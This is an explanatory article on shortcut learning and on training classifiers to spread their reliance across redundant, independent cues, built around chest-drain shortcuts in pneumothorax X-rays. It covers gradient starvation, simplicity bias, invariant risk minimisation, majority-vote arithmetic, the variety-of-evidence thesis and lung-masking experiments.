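# Training models to spread their reliance across redundant, independent evidence

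## What it means for a model to rely on one cue or on several

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. The labels specify the right answer for each example, but not which part of the input the model should use to reach it. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call these the "what" and the "how" of a task, and they use the word cue for whatever a model bases its prediction on. Many inputs contain several cues to the same answer, and a model can be equally accurate on familiar data whether it relies on one of them or several. The difference matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because a model that relies on a single cue goes wrong when that cue no longer indicates the right answer.

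A classifier could identify pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, from any of three cues on a chest X-ray. *Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes how air leaks from the lung into the pleural cavity, the space between the lung and the chest wall, and its pressure makes the lung collapse. The first cue is the thin edge of the collapsed lung, which radiologists look for. The second is the absence, outside that edge, of lung markings, the fine branching lines of the blood vessels. The third is a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out, which appears in many X-rays of pneumothorax patients.

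Unlike the other cues, the drain is a trace of treatment, so it appears only after somebody has made the diagnosis. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, wanted software that would find cases doctors had missed, and a patient with a missed pneumothorax has no drain for it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists the drain among the known shortcuts in medical imaging, along with pen marks in photographs of skin lesions. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably in use. It causes errors under distribution shift, when the data the model is used on differ from its training data, such as after a move from a ward full of treated patients to an emergency department.

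### Redundant and independent cues

A cue is sufficient if a model can predict the answer from it alone about as well as the task requires. Two or more cues are redundant if each carries the information needed for the answer. They are independent if, given the true answer, an error in one doesn't change the probability of errors in the others.

Cues are redundant if each is accurate enough for the task on its own, and independent if their errors are unrelated, so two cues can be both. Suppose that two cues each point to the right answer in 90% of patients, and that 90% is good enough for the task, which makes them redundant. Both are wrong in only 1% of patients if their errors are unrelated, but in 10% if they fail on the same patients. Even the independent cues agree in 82% of patients, because both track the same disease.

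Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, built a theory on cues that have both properties. Their example was classifying university web pages, where one "view" of a page is the words on it and the other is the words in links that point to it. They assumed that either view would be enough to classify the page and that, once the page's class is known, one view gives no further information about the other. Under these assumptions, and a technical condition on learnability, they proved that unlabelled pages alone can raise a weak first guess to arbitrarily high accuracy. Blum and Mitchell took the strength of this result as a reason to doubt that real pages satisfy the independence assumption. The assumption has still been useful in theory, and *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) applies it to training a strong model on labels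 from a weaker one.

Real cues are seldom so independent. The lung edge and the missing markings are both effects of the same pocket of air, and a badly exposed X-ray can hide both. A poor exposure rarely hides the drain, but the drain and the lung edge can still fail together, because doctors decide on treatment largely by the size of the collapse. A small pneumothorax is therefore likely to have both a faint edge and no drain. Even if the drain's errors were independent of the others, it would still be a poor cue for finding untreated patients.

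### Four patterns of reliance

A model with several cues available can combine them in four ways. It may follow one cue and ignore the rest, which is single-cue dependence. It may be able to answer from any one cue alone. It may add up a weighted contribution from each. Or it may need all of them together, and report a pneumothorax only where it finds the lung edge, the missing lung markings and the chest drain. Two interventions help to tell these apart. A deletion test removes one cue, keeps the rest and checks whether the answer changes, while an isolation test keeps one cue and removes the rest.

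| Pattern | Deletion test | Isolation test |
|---|---|---|
| One cue only | Answer fails if the test removes that cue, and is otherwise unaffected | Answer survives on that cue alone |
| Any one cue suffices | Answer survives | Answer survives, whichever cue remains |
| Pooled by weight | Score drops by the weight of the missing cue, and the answer may or may not survive | Answer survives if the remaining cue has enough weight |
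| All cues needed together | Answer fails | Answer fails |

Training for spread reliance is meant to produce models that can answer from any one cue, or models that pool cues with weights even enough that no single cue decides the answer. A model that needs every cue also uses several, but it is not the goal, because each extra cue gives it another way to fail.

"Any one suffices" means that the model can still recover the right answer, positive or negative, when only one cue is left, not that any single positive sign should trigger the diagnosis. If three cues each independently raised a false alarm in 10% of healthy patients, diagnosing on any single positive sign would raise a false alarm in 27% of them. A majority vote among the same cues, which pools them with equal weights, would do so in 2.8%.

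In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found similar logic inside language models. They broke circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a given task, into OR, ADDER and AND gates. These correspond to "any one suffices", "pooled" and "all needed", although a gate's inputs are components of the network, not cues in the data. OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined necessary paths for different functions. Chen and colleagues also showed that a common way of finding circuits, which corrupts components of a normal run and checks the output, cannot recover a complete OR gate because a backup takes over. Deleting input cues to test reliance has the same limitation. If the answer stays the same without the lung edge, the model may never have used the edge, or it may have used it and had another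 cue to fall back on.

### Why training tends to settle on one cue

Neural networks learn by adjusting their weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the output. For a yes-or-no question, the output is a logit z, a score whose sign gives the answer and whose size gives the confidence. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50% and 4 means 98.2%. The loss measures how little probability the model gave to the right answer. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

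For an image that shows a pneumothorax, the usual logistic loss is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of a pneumothorax. The slope of this loss with respect to the logit has size 1 − p, and this factor scales the update of every weight. For a weight on cue B, the lung edge, the step is the learning rate times the value of cue B times (1 − p). At the start of training p is about 0.5, so 1 − p is also about 0.5. Suppose the network learns cue A first, say the drain, and A alone brings the logit to 4. Then p is 0.982 and 1 − p is 0.018, about 3.6% of its starting value. The lung edge is as informative as before, but the loss is already low, so the updates that would teach the network to use the edge are small.

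Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). In their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled in training, though only for a simplified, linearised kind of network. In a small demonstration, they trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes. When a small shift left a narrow gap between the classes, it ignored the vertical axis, and neither longer training nor the standard regularisers changed that. Their proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises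 large logits. They also pointed out that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker cues protects the model from overfitting if the dominant cue stays valid in use.

Starvation is worst when the cues always agree. If a drain-following network outputs a logit of −4 for a pneumothorax patient without a drain, the learning signal on that image is 0.982, about as much as from 55 images combined on which the drain gives the right answer. A modest number of these exceptions may therefore be enough to teach the network about the lung edge, depending on what else it can use to fit them.

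A second cause of single-cue dependence is a difference in scale between cues. Suppose a linear model has two cues that are always right, each equal to +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, and the weighted sum must reach at least 1 on the correct side. Any two weights that add up to 1 meet this requirement. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives each cue a weight of 1/2. If cue A is made ten times larger, with values of +10 and −10, the condition becomes 10a + b = 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are a = 10/101 and b = 1/101. Cue A then contributes 100/101 of the prediction and cue B contributes 1/101. If A disappeared, B would still give the right sign in this noiseless case, but the margin would fall from 1 to 1/101, small enough for a little noise to erase.

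A model can rely on the larger of two cues even when it is the less reliable one. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples that contained a perfect cue, a shortcut ten times its size that was right 90% of the time, and 298 columns of noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It had followed the shortcut on most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions, so the strong learning signal from those exceptions did not teach it to rely on the perfect cue instead.

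*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to contradict this. It distinguishes a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it, and reports that linear models were relatively unbiased towards the more available cue. This is probably because the classes overlapped. When classes overlap and there are few spare dimensions, logistic training has one best solution, and making a cue larger only shrinks its weight to compensate. The preference for small weights decides the outcome when many solutions fit the data perfectly, as in Puli and colleagues' experiment. Neural networks showed the bias even with overlapping classes. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and more depth made it worse. In synthetic images, a standard vision network relied more on the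 object that covered more pixels, even when the smaller one was more predictive. The same bias would favour the drain, which is a conspicuous tube, over the lung edge, which is a hairline.

A cue can also contribute to a network's score without affecting its decisions. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained pneumothorax classifiers on data in which drains mostly went with the disease, then tested them on images where the presence or absence of a drain suggested the wrong diagnosis. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). One network's AUC was 0.23. Recalibrating its scores separately for patients with and without drains raised the AUC to 0.73 without any retraining. If the scores had reflected only the drain, the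 AUC would have been near 0.5 after recalibration. The network had therefore been combining both cues, but it weighted the drain so heavily that the lung's appearance had little effect on the result.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiments on this tendency in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Simplicity bias means that standard training tends to find simple solutions, and until then researchers had mostly credited it with helping networks to generalise. Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they measured a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes using that cue alone. A simple cue needed one piece, while a complex cue, which placed the two classes in five or seven alternating slabs, needed four or six.

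Shuffling a cue's values across examples breaks its link with the label, which shows whether a trained network relies on that cue. In one test, a network had one simple cue and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling all 249 complex cues left the network's AUC at 1.0, while shuffling the simple one lowered it to 0.5. AUC here is the area under the precision-recall curve, and 0.5 means that the cue's information is gone. The complex cues were learnable, since networks trained without the simple cue used them to reach 100% accuracy.

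The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit, zero or one, on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half identified the class. Four standard vision networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In a third experiment, the complex cues were always right and the simple cue was right only 95% of the time. The networks still followed the simple cue, and reached about 95% accuracy on a task they could have solved perfectly. This last finding is the hardest to reconcile with the view that training picks the best available cue, because the networks lost accuracy even without any distribution shift.

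*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines simplicity bias and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photograph task and reports networks that attend to the photograph, based on a spectral analysis that treats the top ranks as the most important features. The total neglect of the photograph reported in 2020 therefore seems to result from a particular way of training, not from a limit on what networks can learn from such data.

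### When more data moves a learner off the simple cue

If simple cues win, it is natural to ask whether more data would change the result. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer with an idea from information theory, minimum description length. They treat learning as the search for the shortest way of writing down the training labels. The description has two parts: the model itself, and the corrections needed where the model predicts the labels badly. For N examples, the cost that differs between models is

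total cost = bits to describe the model + N × excess bits per example.

The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drain model takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per image, while a lung-edge model takes 5,000 bits and wastes 0.1 per image. With 10,000 images, the drain model has the lower total, at 4,000 bits against 6,000. The totals are equal at 20,000 images. With 40,000, the lung-edge model has the lower total, at 9,000 bits against 13,000.

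Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits, training networks to tell whether each digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable cue. A small watermark was highly predictive, but using it meant memorising many arbitrary patterns specific to the image's source. The theory predicted the dataset sizes at which networks would switch between cues, and across a range of settings these predictions correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks did switch. With more data, the networks first moved from colour to the digit's shape, which is the robust cue. In the watermark experiments, still more data moved them from shape to the watermark, which would fail on images from a new source. More data can therefore increase reliance on an unreliable cue if that cue is complex and highly predictive, although it helps when the cue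 is simple and weakly predictive.

The account describes an ideal learner, and real training may fall short of it. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks on cues whose difficulty he could set exactly. Each cue was the parity (odd or even) of a hidden subset of bits. With a fixed number of training steps and 80,000 examples, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, did no better than guessing on an 18-bit cue, even on its training data. It did better with 8,000 examples and the same number of steps, and it learned the cue perfectly with 80,000 examples and ten times as many steps. Transformers also showed a stronger simplicity bias than plain multilayer networks. When Paren offered five weak, simple cues alongside one perfect but highly complex cue, the transformer failed to learn the perfect cue at either data scale he tried.

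Under the compression account, if the drain predicted every training label, adding the lung edge would lengthen the description of the model without reducing the bits needed to encode the labels. More data of the same kind would not change that. Marty and colleagues compare only models that use separate cues, but the same arithmetic extends to a model that pools two. If two cues are again each right in 90% of patients, half of whom are sick, encoding each label with one cue takes 0.47 bits. Adding the second cue leaves this at 0.47 bits if it makes exactly the same errors, but reduces it to 0.26 if its errors are independent. In the independent case, a second cue that takes 4,000 bits to describe shortens the total description after about 19,000 images. Ordinary training should therefore favor adding a second cue only when it can correct mistakes that the first makes in the training data.

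## Deciding whether several cues are better than one

To make a model use several cues, a developer usually has to change the training data or method, which sometimes lowers accuracy. The model should then keep working when one cue fails, and an auditor should be able to see the failure. But the extra cues can fail too, and a simple calculation shows when they help or do harm.

### A majority vote among three cues

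If three cues each answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases, and their errors are independent, a model that relies on one of them is right in 90% of cases. A model that takes a majority vote is right in 97.2% of cases, because all three cues are right in 72.9% (0.9³) and exactly two are right in 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1).

Suppose cue A stops working once the model is in use. It may turn to noise and be right half the time, or it may invert and be wrong 90% of the time. A chest drain could invert as a cue on a ward where most patients with drains have recovered and the new cases are still untreated. If A inverts, the vote is right when B and C are both right (81%) or when A and exactly one of them are right (18% × 10% = 1.8%), for a total of 82.8%.

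| Situation | Vote is right | Model on A alone is right | Model on C alone is right | All three cues agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cues work | 97.2% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| A turns to noise | 90% | 50% | 90% | 41% |
| A inverts | 82.8% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| A and B invert | 17.2% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| All three invert | 2.8% | 10% | 10% | 73% |

When A inverts, the vote is far more accurate than a model that relies on A, but less accurate than one that relies on C. The vote is therefore the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which cue will fail. If the developer picks one cue at random and one of the three then inverts, the expected accuracy is (90 + 90 + 10)/3 = 63.3%, compared with 82.8% for the vote.

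The last column of the table shows the benefit for auditing. All the cues agree in about 73 of 100 ordinary cases, but in about 9 of 100 after A inverts. An auditor can measure this drop without knowing the right answers. Comparing the cues in pairs also suggests which one changed, since B and C still agree in 82% of cases while A agrees with each of them in 18%. A model that relies on A alone gives no such warning, because if half the patients are sick, it calls half of them sick both before and after the inversion.

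This check needs a separate reading of each cue, which a vote supplies. If a network blends the cues into one score, the auditor would have to recover the readings with isolation tests.

### When cues fail together

If A and B invert together, the vote is right in only 17.2% of cases, while C alone would still be right in 90%. The drop in agreement still shows that something is wrong, but the pairwise comparison now wrongly points to C, because A and B agree with each other in 82% of cases and each agrees with C in only 18%. An auditor would need some labelled cases to find out which cues had failed. If all three invert, agreement returns to 73% and there is no warning.

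Shared errors also reduce the benefit of voting when no cue has inverted. If the three cues are wrong on exactly the same cases, the vote is right in 90% of them, no better than one cue. Suppose instead that half of each cue's errors have a common cause, such as a badly exposed X-ray, that makes all three wrong in 5% of cases, and that the remaining errors are independent. The vote is then right in 94.2% of cases, and adding more cues with the same weakness could not raise this above 95%. A vote can even be less accurate than the individual cues. If A and B are wrong together in 5% of cases, B and C in another 5%, and A and C in another 5%, each cue is still right in 90% of cases but the vote is right in only 85%.

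A shared model can be a strong common cause of failure in AI agents. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. Two independent agents that each failed 10% of the time would both fail on about 5% of such missions. Using a different model for one agent significantly weakened the association between their failures, but when the models already differed, using models from different vendors made no significant difference.

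Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite McDonnell and colleagues (2026), who found that 57.2% of errors in a three-agent system occurred when the agents agreed. In the three-cue vote with independent errors, the cues are unanimous in only 3.6% of the vote's errors. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is right when the sources share a cause of error.

### Relying only on stable cues

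The main alternative to spreading reliance is invariant learning, which tries to restrict a model to cues whose link to the answer is the same everywhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a network can learn to recognise the landscape instead of the animal and then misclassify a cow on a beach. The paper calls such shortcuts spurious correlations.

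Their remedy needs training data from several known environments, such as countries or hospitals. If pasture appears behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and pasture varies, so the model should discard it. Developers usually shuffle data from different sources together, which destroys the information about how such links vary.

Suppose the drain gives the right answer for 80% of patients at one hospital and 90% at another, while the lung edge is right for 90% at both. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the best contribution of a cue to the logit is the logarithm of its odds of being right. For the drain this is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 at one hospital and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 at the other, so no single weight is best for both. For the lung edge it is 2.20 at both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this difference by adding a penalty to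 the average loss for each environment, which here means each hospital. The penalty is the square of the rate at which the loss changes when the model's output is scaled slightly. A model that uses only the lung edge, with the right weight, has a penalty of zero.

If the drain predicted correctly for 90% of patients at both hospitals, it would pass the same test. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how much variation IRM needs, assuming unlimited data from each environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the ideal predictor, which uses all the stable features and nothing else, only if there are more environments than unstable features. With 20 unstable features, IRM would need at least 21 hospitals.

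In the non-linear case, the one that applies to deep networks, they proved that there is a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRM objective and behaves almost identically to the ideal one on the training data, yet has almost zero accuracy when the unstable correlations reverse. The proof doesn't show that training will find this predictor, but a developer could not rule that out from performance on the training data.

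Invariant learning also needs enough examples. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM trained on 500 images of coloured digits scored 10 points lower than a comparison model given the images in greyscale. The gap shrank with 2,000 images. *GRIT* (2025) replaces environments with pairs of examples that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the same bird against two backgrounds. It uses the differences within pairs to estimate the irrelevant directions in the model's features, and removes those directions before fitting the classifier. Suitable pairs can be hard to find. For example, X-rays taken before and after a chest drain is inserted would not work, because the drain also lets the lung expand again.

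Discarding every cue that varies can remove too much information. *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) describes a stress detector that used only the 257 features that showed no significant differences between groups of people. When trained on a control group, it generalised poorly to people with opioid use disorder. The study suggests that the discarded features carried information the detector needed.

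In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) defend the opposite approach, which is to use many unstable cues so that none has much influence. They imagine two models that classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but the first also uses the background and the second also uses the fur. For a brown dog on grass, the first model scores dog 0.4 and cow 0.6, while the second scores dog 0.4 and camel 0.6. Both models are wrong, but averaging their scores gives the right answer, with dog at 0.4 and cow and camel at 0.3 each.

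The example works because the unstable cues point to different wrong answers when they fail. In their mathematical model, Lin and colleagues assume that each unstable cue breaks independently of the others and then points to a class at random. Using several cues helps less on a yes-or-no question, because there is only one wrong answer and every misleading cue points to it. In their analysis, combining two models can also do harm if one has learned several stable cues and the other none. Experiments give the approach some support. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that ensembles of small models, including language models, do better than larger models under distribution shift.

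The dispute is partly about how to measure success. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its loss in the worst possible environment. By that standard, if C is stable and A and B could invert together, C alone is the better choice, however unlikely the inversion is. By average accuracy, the vote can still be better. If A and B invert together with probability s, the vote's expected accuracy is 97.2% − 80% × s, which is higher than C's 90% as long as s is below 9%. If they invert independently, the vote is better as long as each inverts with a probability below 18.75%.

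### When the training data fit several rules

The argument for spreading reliance in AI alignment starts from underspecification. Training data often fit several rules or goals equally well, and training settles on one that nobody chose. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right learned to run right rather than to get the coin. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that this limits what testing can establish, since two networks with equal training performance may compute their answers differently and so behave differently in new situations. Most alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by shaping the training data, so they face the same problem.

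Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe how the wrong rule could win, using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks. For n training examples, a candidate solution has a cost of approximately

cost = n × average loss + λ × ln n,

where λ measures the solution's complexity. Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lower cost, much the same trade-off as in the compression account of simplicity bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple, misaligned solution has an average loss 0.001 higher than the intended one but a λ that is lower by 10. The misaligned solution is then favoured until n reaches about 117,000. If both fit the data equally well, more data of the same kind only increases the simpler one's lead. These results concern Bayesian inference, and whether gradient descent has the same preferences is a hypothesis.

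A model that kept several rules that fit the data could at least show where they disagree, so that a person could say which one was meant. The three-cue vote has the same audit benefit, but the benefit of voting itself does not carry over to goals so easily. The lung edge and the missing lung markings are evidence about the same fact, so if they disagree, one of them is wrong. "Run right" and "get the coin" are different goals, and counting the rules that fit the data does not reveal which one the designers wanted. Several variants of a wrong rule could outvote the intended one, or the model might not have learned the intended rule at all. For goals, then, keeping several rules is useful mainly because their disagreements show the designers what they still need to specify.

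### Cues that attackers can change and cues that should not count

Each extra cue gives an attacker something else to manipulate. If an attacker can make cue A wrong in every case, the vote is right only when B and C are both right, which is 81% of the time. A model that relies on C alone would stay at 90%. But if the attacker can choose which cue to change, a single-cue model is always wrong, while the vote stays at 81%. An attacker who controls two cues decides every vote. Spreading reliance therefore helps against an attacker who can manipulate any one cue, but not if the extra cues are much easier to manipulate than the original.

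A vote also limits how much one cue can harm accuracy. In a model that adds up unbounded scores, a single extreme value can outweigh all the others. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found that changing a spurious feature at test time substantially lowered the accuracy of models that used it alongside relevant features.

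Other cues should not be used even if they are accurate. A person's race may help a model predict an outcome even though law or ethics forbids its use. Khani and Liang cite toxic-comment detectors that give different scores to "I'm gay" and "I'm straight". Rewarding a model for using more cues could lead it to use such cues too. Invariant learning would not necessarily exclude them, because a prejudice that affects the labels equally in every environment passes the test for stability.

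Removing a forbidden cue can raise or lower a model's accuracy. In an example from the same paper, the model must predict y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the solution with the smallest weights is y = 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With s, it is y = z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. The model that uses s is exactly right if α is 2, so removing s makes it worse, but removing s makes it better if α is −2. Different groups of people can differ in the features that the training data did not cover, so the same removal may help one group and harm another.

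Removing one cue can also increase reliance on others. When a model was trained to detect lipstick in photographs of celebrities, removing hair colour made it more sensitive to earrings. Khani and Liang removed a spurious feature while keeping similar average accuracy by training on additional unlabelled data. A developer therefore has to decide which cues the model should not use before spreading reliance, and then check that no substitute has replaced them.

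### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about the evidence for scientific hypotheses. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) describes the thesis that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann) derives counterexamples to this seemingly obvious thesis from a simple model of scientific instruments.

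In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it always gives the right result. Otherwise it gives a positive result with probability a, whatever the truth. Two positive results from independent instruments confirm a hypothesis more strongly than two from the same instrument only if

1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0.

Suppose that instruments test a hypothesis directly, and that the hypothesis starts with a 50% probability of being true. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable (r = 0.2), and an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true (a = 0.2). Two positive results from one instrument have a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 if it is false, so they raise the probability of the hypothesis to 87.9%. Two positive results from different instruments raise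 it to only 83.5%. Repeating the test on one instrument gives stronger support here because an unreliable instrument rarely gives a positive result, so two in a row are good evidence that the instrument works.

Claveau, in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), objects to treating an unreliable instrument as random. If it is biased instead, and gives the same result every time, repeating the measurement adds nothing. In the example, a second positive result from the same instrument leaves the probability at 69.2%, while one from an independent instrument raises it to 83.5%. With this change, the thesis holds when comparing fully independent sources with fully dependent ones, though not for every degree of independence in between. A trained neural network is also more like the biased instrument, because it normally misreads the same shortcut in the same way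 each time.

In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier distinguish between evidence from different sources and evidence about different consequences of the hypothesis. In one of their examples, the source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and each consequence has a 33% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report from the same source leaves it at 79% if it is about the same consequence, but lowers it to 67% if it is about a different one, because getting two such rare findings from one source makes it more likely that the source is biased towards positive reports.

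A single network that uses several cues resembles this case because it is one source reporting on several consequences. Using a separate model for each cue would also vary the sources. In Claveau and Grenier's model, evidence that is fully independent in both respects always confirms more strongly than evidence that is independent in neither, but a partial increase in variety can weaken confirmation. For about 28% of the value combinations they examined, making the consequences slightly more independent did not strengthen confirmation. They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

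Later work has changed the assumptions but has not restored a general rule. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that the earlier models treat an unreliable source as completely uninformative, and offers a different account of unreliability. In *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, Landes and Destercke (2025) examined two versions of the thesis for cases where no single exact probability is available, and found that both can fail.

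### When the aim is worth adopting

Spreading reliance makes most sense when a developer expects some cue to fail, cannot tell which, and has reason to think the cues will fail separately. Independent errors on the training data are not enough to show that they will, because two cues may make unrelated mistakes at one hospital and still both reverse their relationship to the label after a change of scanner or treatment policy. The developer therefore needs data from changed conditions, or at least knowledge of what produces each cue and what could disrupt it.

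The extra cues also have to be accurate enough. If one cue is right in 90% of cases and two others are right in 60%, with independent errors, a majority vote is right in only 79.2%. Both weaker cues have to be right in more than 75% of cases before an equal vote beats the strong cue alone. Weighting the cues by their log-odds avoids this loss of accuracy, but with cues this unequal, the strong one determines every answer, so the model again depends on a single cue.

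Adding less stable cues is hard to justify when one cue is good enough alone, the developer has strong evidence that it is stable, and a single bad environment could do serious harm. A developer can also combine the two approaches by first excluding cues that are forbidden or likely to fail, and then spreading reliance over the rest. Using several cues helps with auditing only if somebody monitors whether they agree and obtains labels when agreement drops. A model that can reach an answer from several cues is also harder to correct if that answer turns out to be wrong.

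For the pneumothorax classifier, this means excluding the drain and training the model to use both the lung edge and the missing lung markings. A bad exposure can hide both, so a cue from outside the image, such as weak breath sounds noted before the X-ray, would probably protect the model better than a third sign on the same image.

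## Listing the cues and testing whether they are sufficient and independent

To train a model to use several cues, developers first have to know which cues the data contain, how well each predicts the answer alone, and whether they fail on the same cases. Developers usually divide the input into groups, such as regions of an image, types of scan or parts of a clinical note, and train a separate model on each. They then compare these models with one trained on the whole input and with a simple baseline trained only on metadata, such as the patient's age and sex.

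If a model trained on one group does about as well as the model trained on everything, that group contains a sufficient cue. Sufficiency is a property of the data, so it holds whether or not the full model uses the cue. A poor result doesn't rule out a sufficient cue, because a different network, or the same one trained on more data, might still learn it.

One group should hold whatever ought to be irrelevant, such as the area outside the lungs. If a model does well on it, the data contain a cue the developer has not listed. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three other ways to find hidden subgroups: labelling them by hand, looking for patterns in a model's errors, and clustering the images automatically. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important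 subgroups.

### Masking the lungs in chest X-rays

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, divided chest X-rays into the lungs and everything else. They took 93,203 images from PadChest, a Spanish hospital dataset, and trained networks to detect pneumothorax, pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lung), atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They prepared five versions of the data:

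- the full images
- images with the exact outline of the lungs blacked out
- images with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- images that kept only the exact outline of the lungs
- images that kept only the rectangle

Covering the lungs with a rectangle hides their shape, which remains visible when only the area inside their exact outline is removed. For each version, the researchers trained five copies of DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on different splits of the training data.

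The networks did well on all five versions when the training and test images had the same masking. On effusion their AUCs lay between 0.85 and 0.93, even with the lungs boxed out, and on pneumonia the networks trained with the lungs boxed out still reached 0.74. The metadata baseline, which used only birth year, sex and X-ray beam direction, scored 0.72 on effusion and 0.60 on pneumonia. Beam direction is informative probably because patients too ill to stand are X-rayed in bed, from the front. The edges of the images evidently contained more information than the metadata.

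Networks trained on full images also did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone, for all five conditions. When only the area inside the exact lung outline was visible, they were near or below chance on atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia. The masking itself partly explains this. A tight mask may cut off effusion, which collects at the edge of the lung, and the full training images never showed lungs on a black background. The networks trained on masked images are better evidence because their training included the masking.

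To find out whether a doctor could use the same information, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 images, three for each condition and version. The resident found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions in the images without lungs. One was an enlarged heart, still visible between the blacked-out lungs. This was a small test with one reader, who also found some full images hard to judge without knowing the beam direction. Still, it suggests that the networks were mostly using something other than the signs doctors look for.

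The information outside the lungs was also of little use at a different hospital. On 22,004 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), networks trained without the lungs had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, while those trained on full images reached 0.72 on effusion and on cardiomegaly. Training on the lungs alone did not help consistently. It gave an AUC of 0.53 on effusion, but its 0.60 on pneumothorax was the best result for that condition. The test images were all unmasked, so for networks trained on masked images, both the type of image and the hospital were new.

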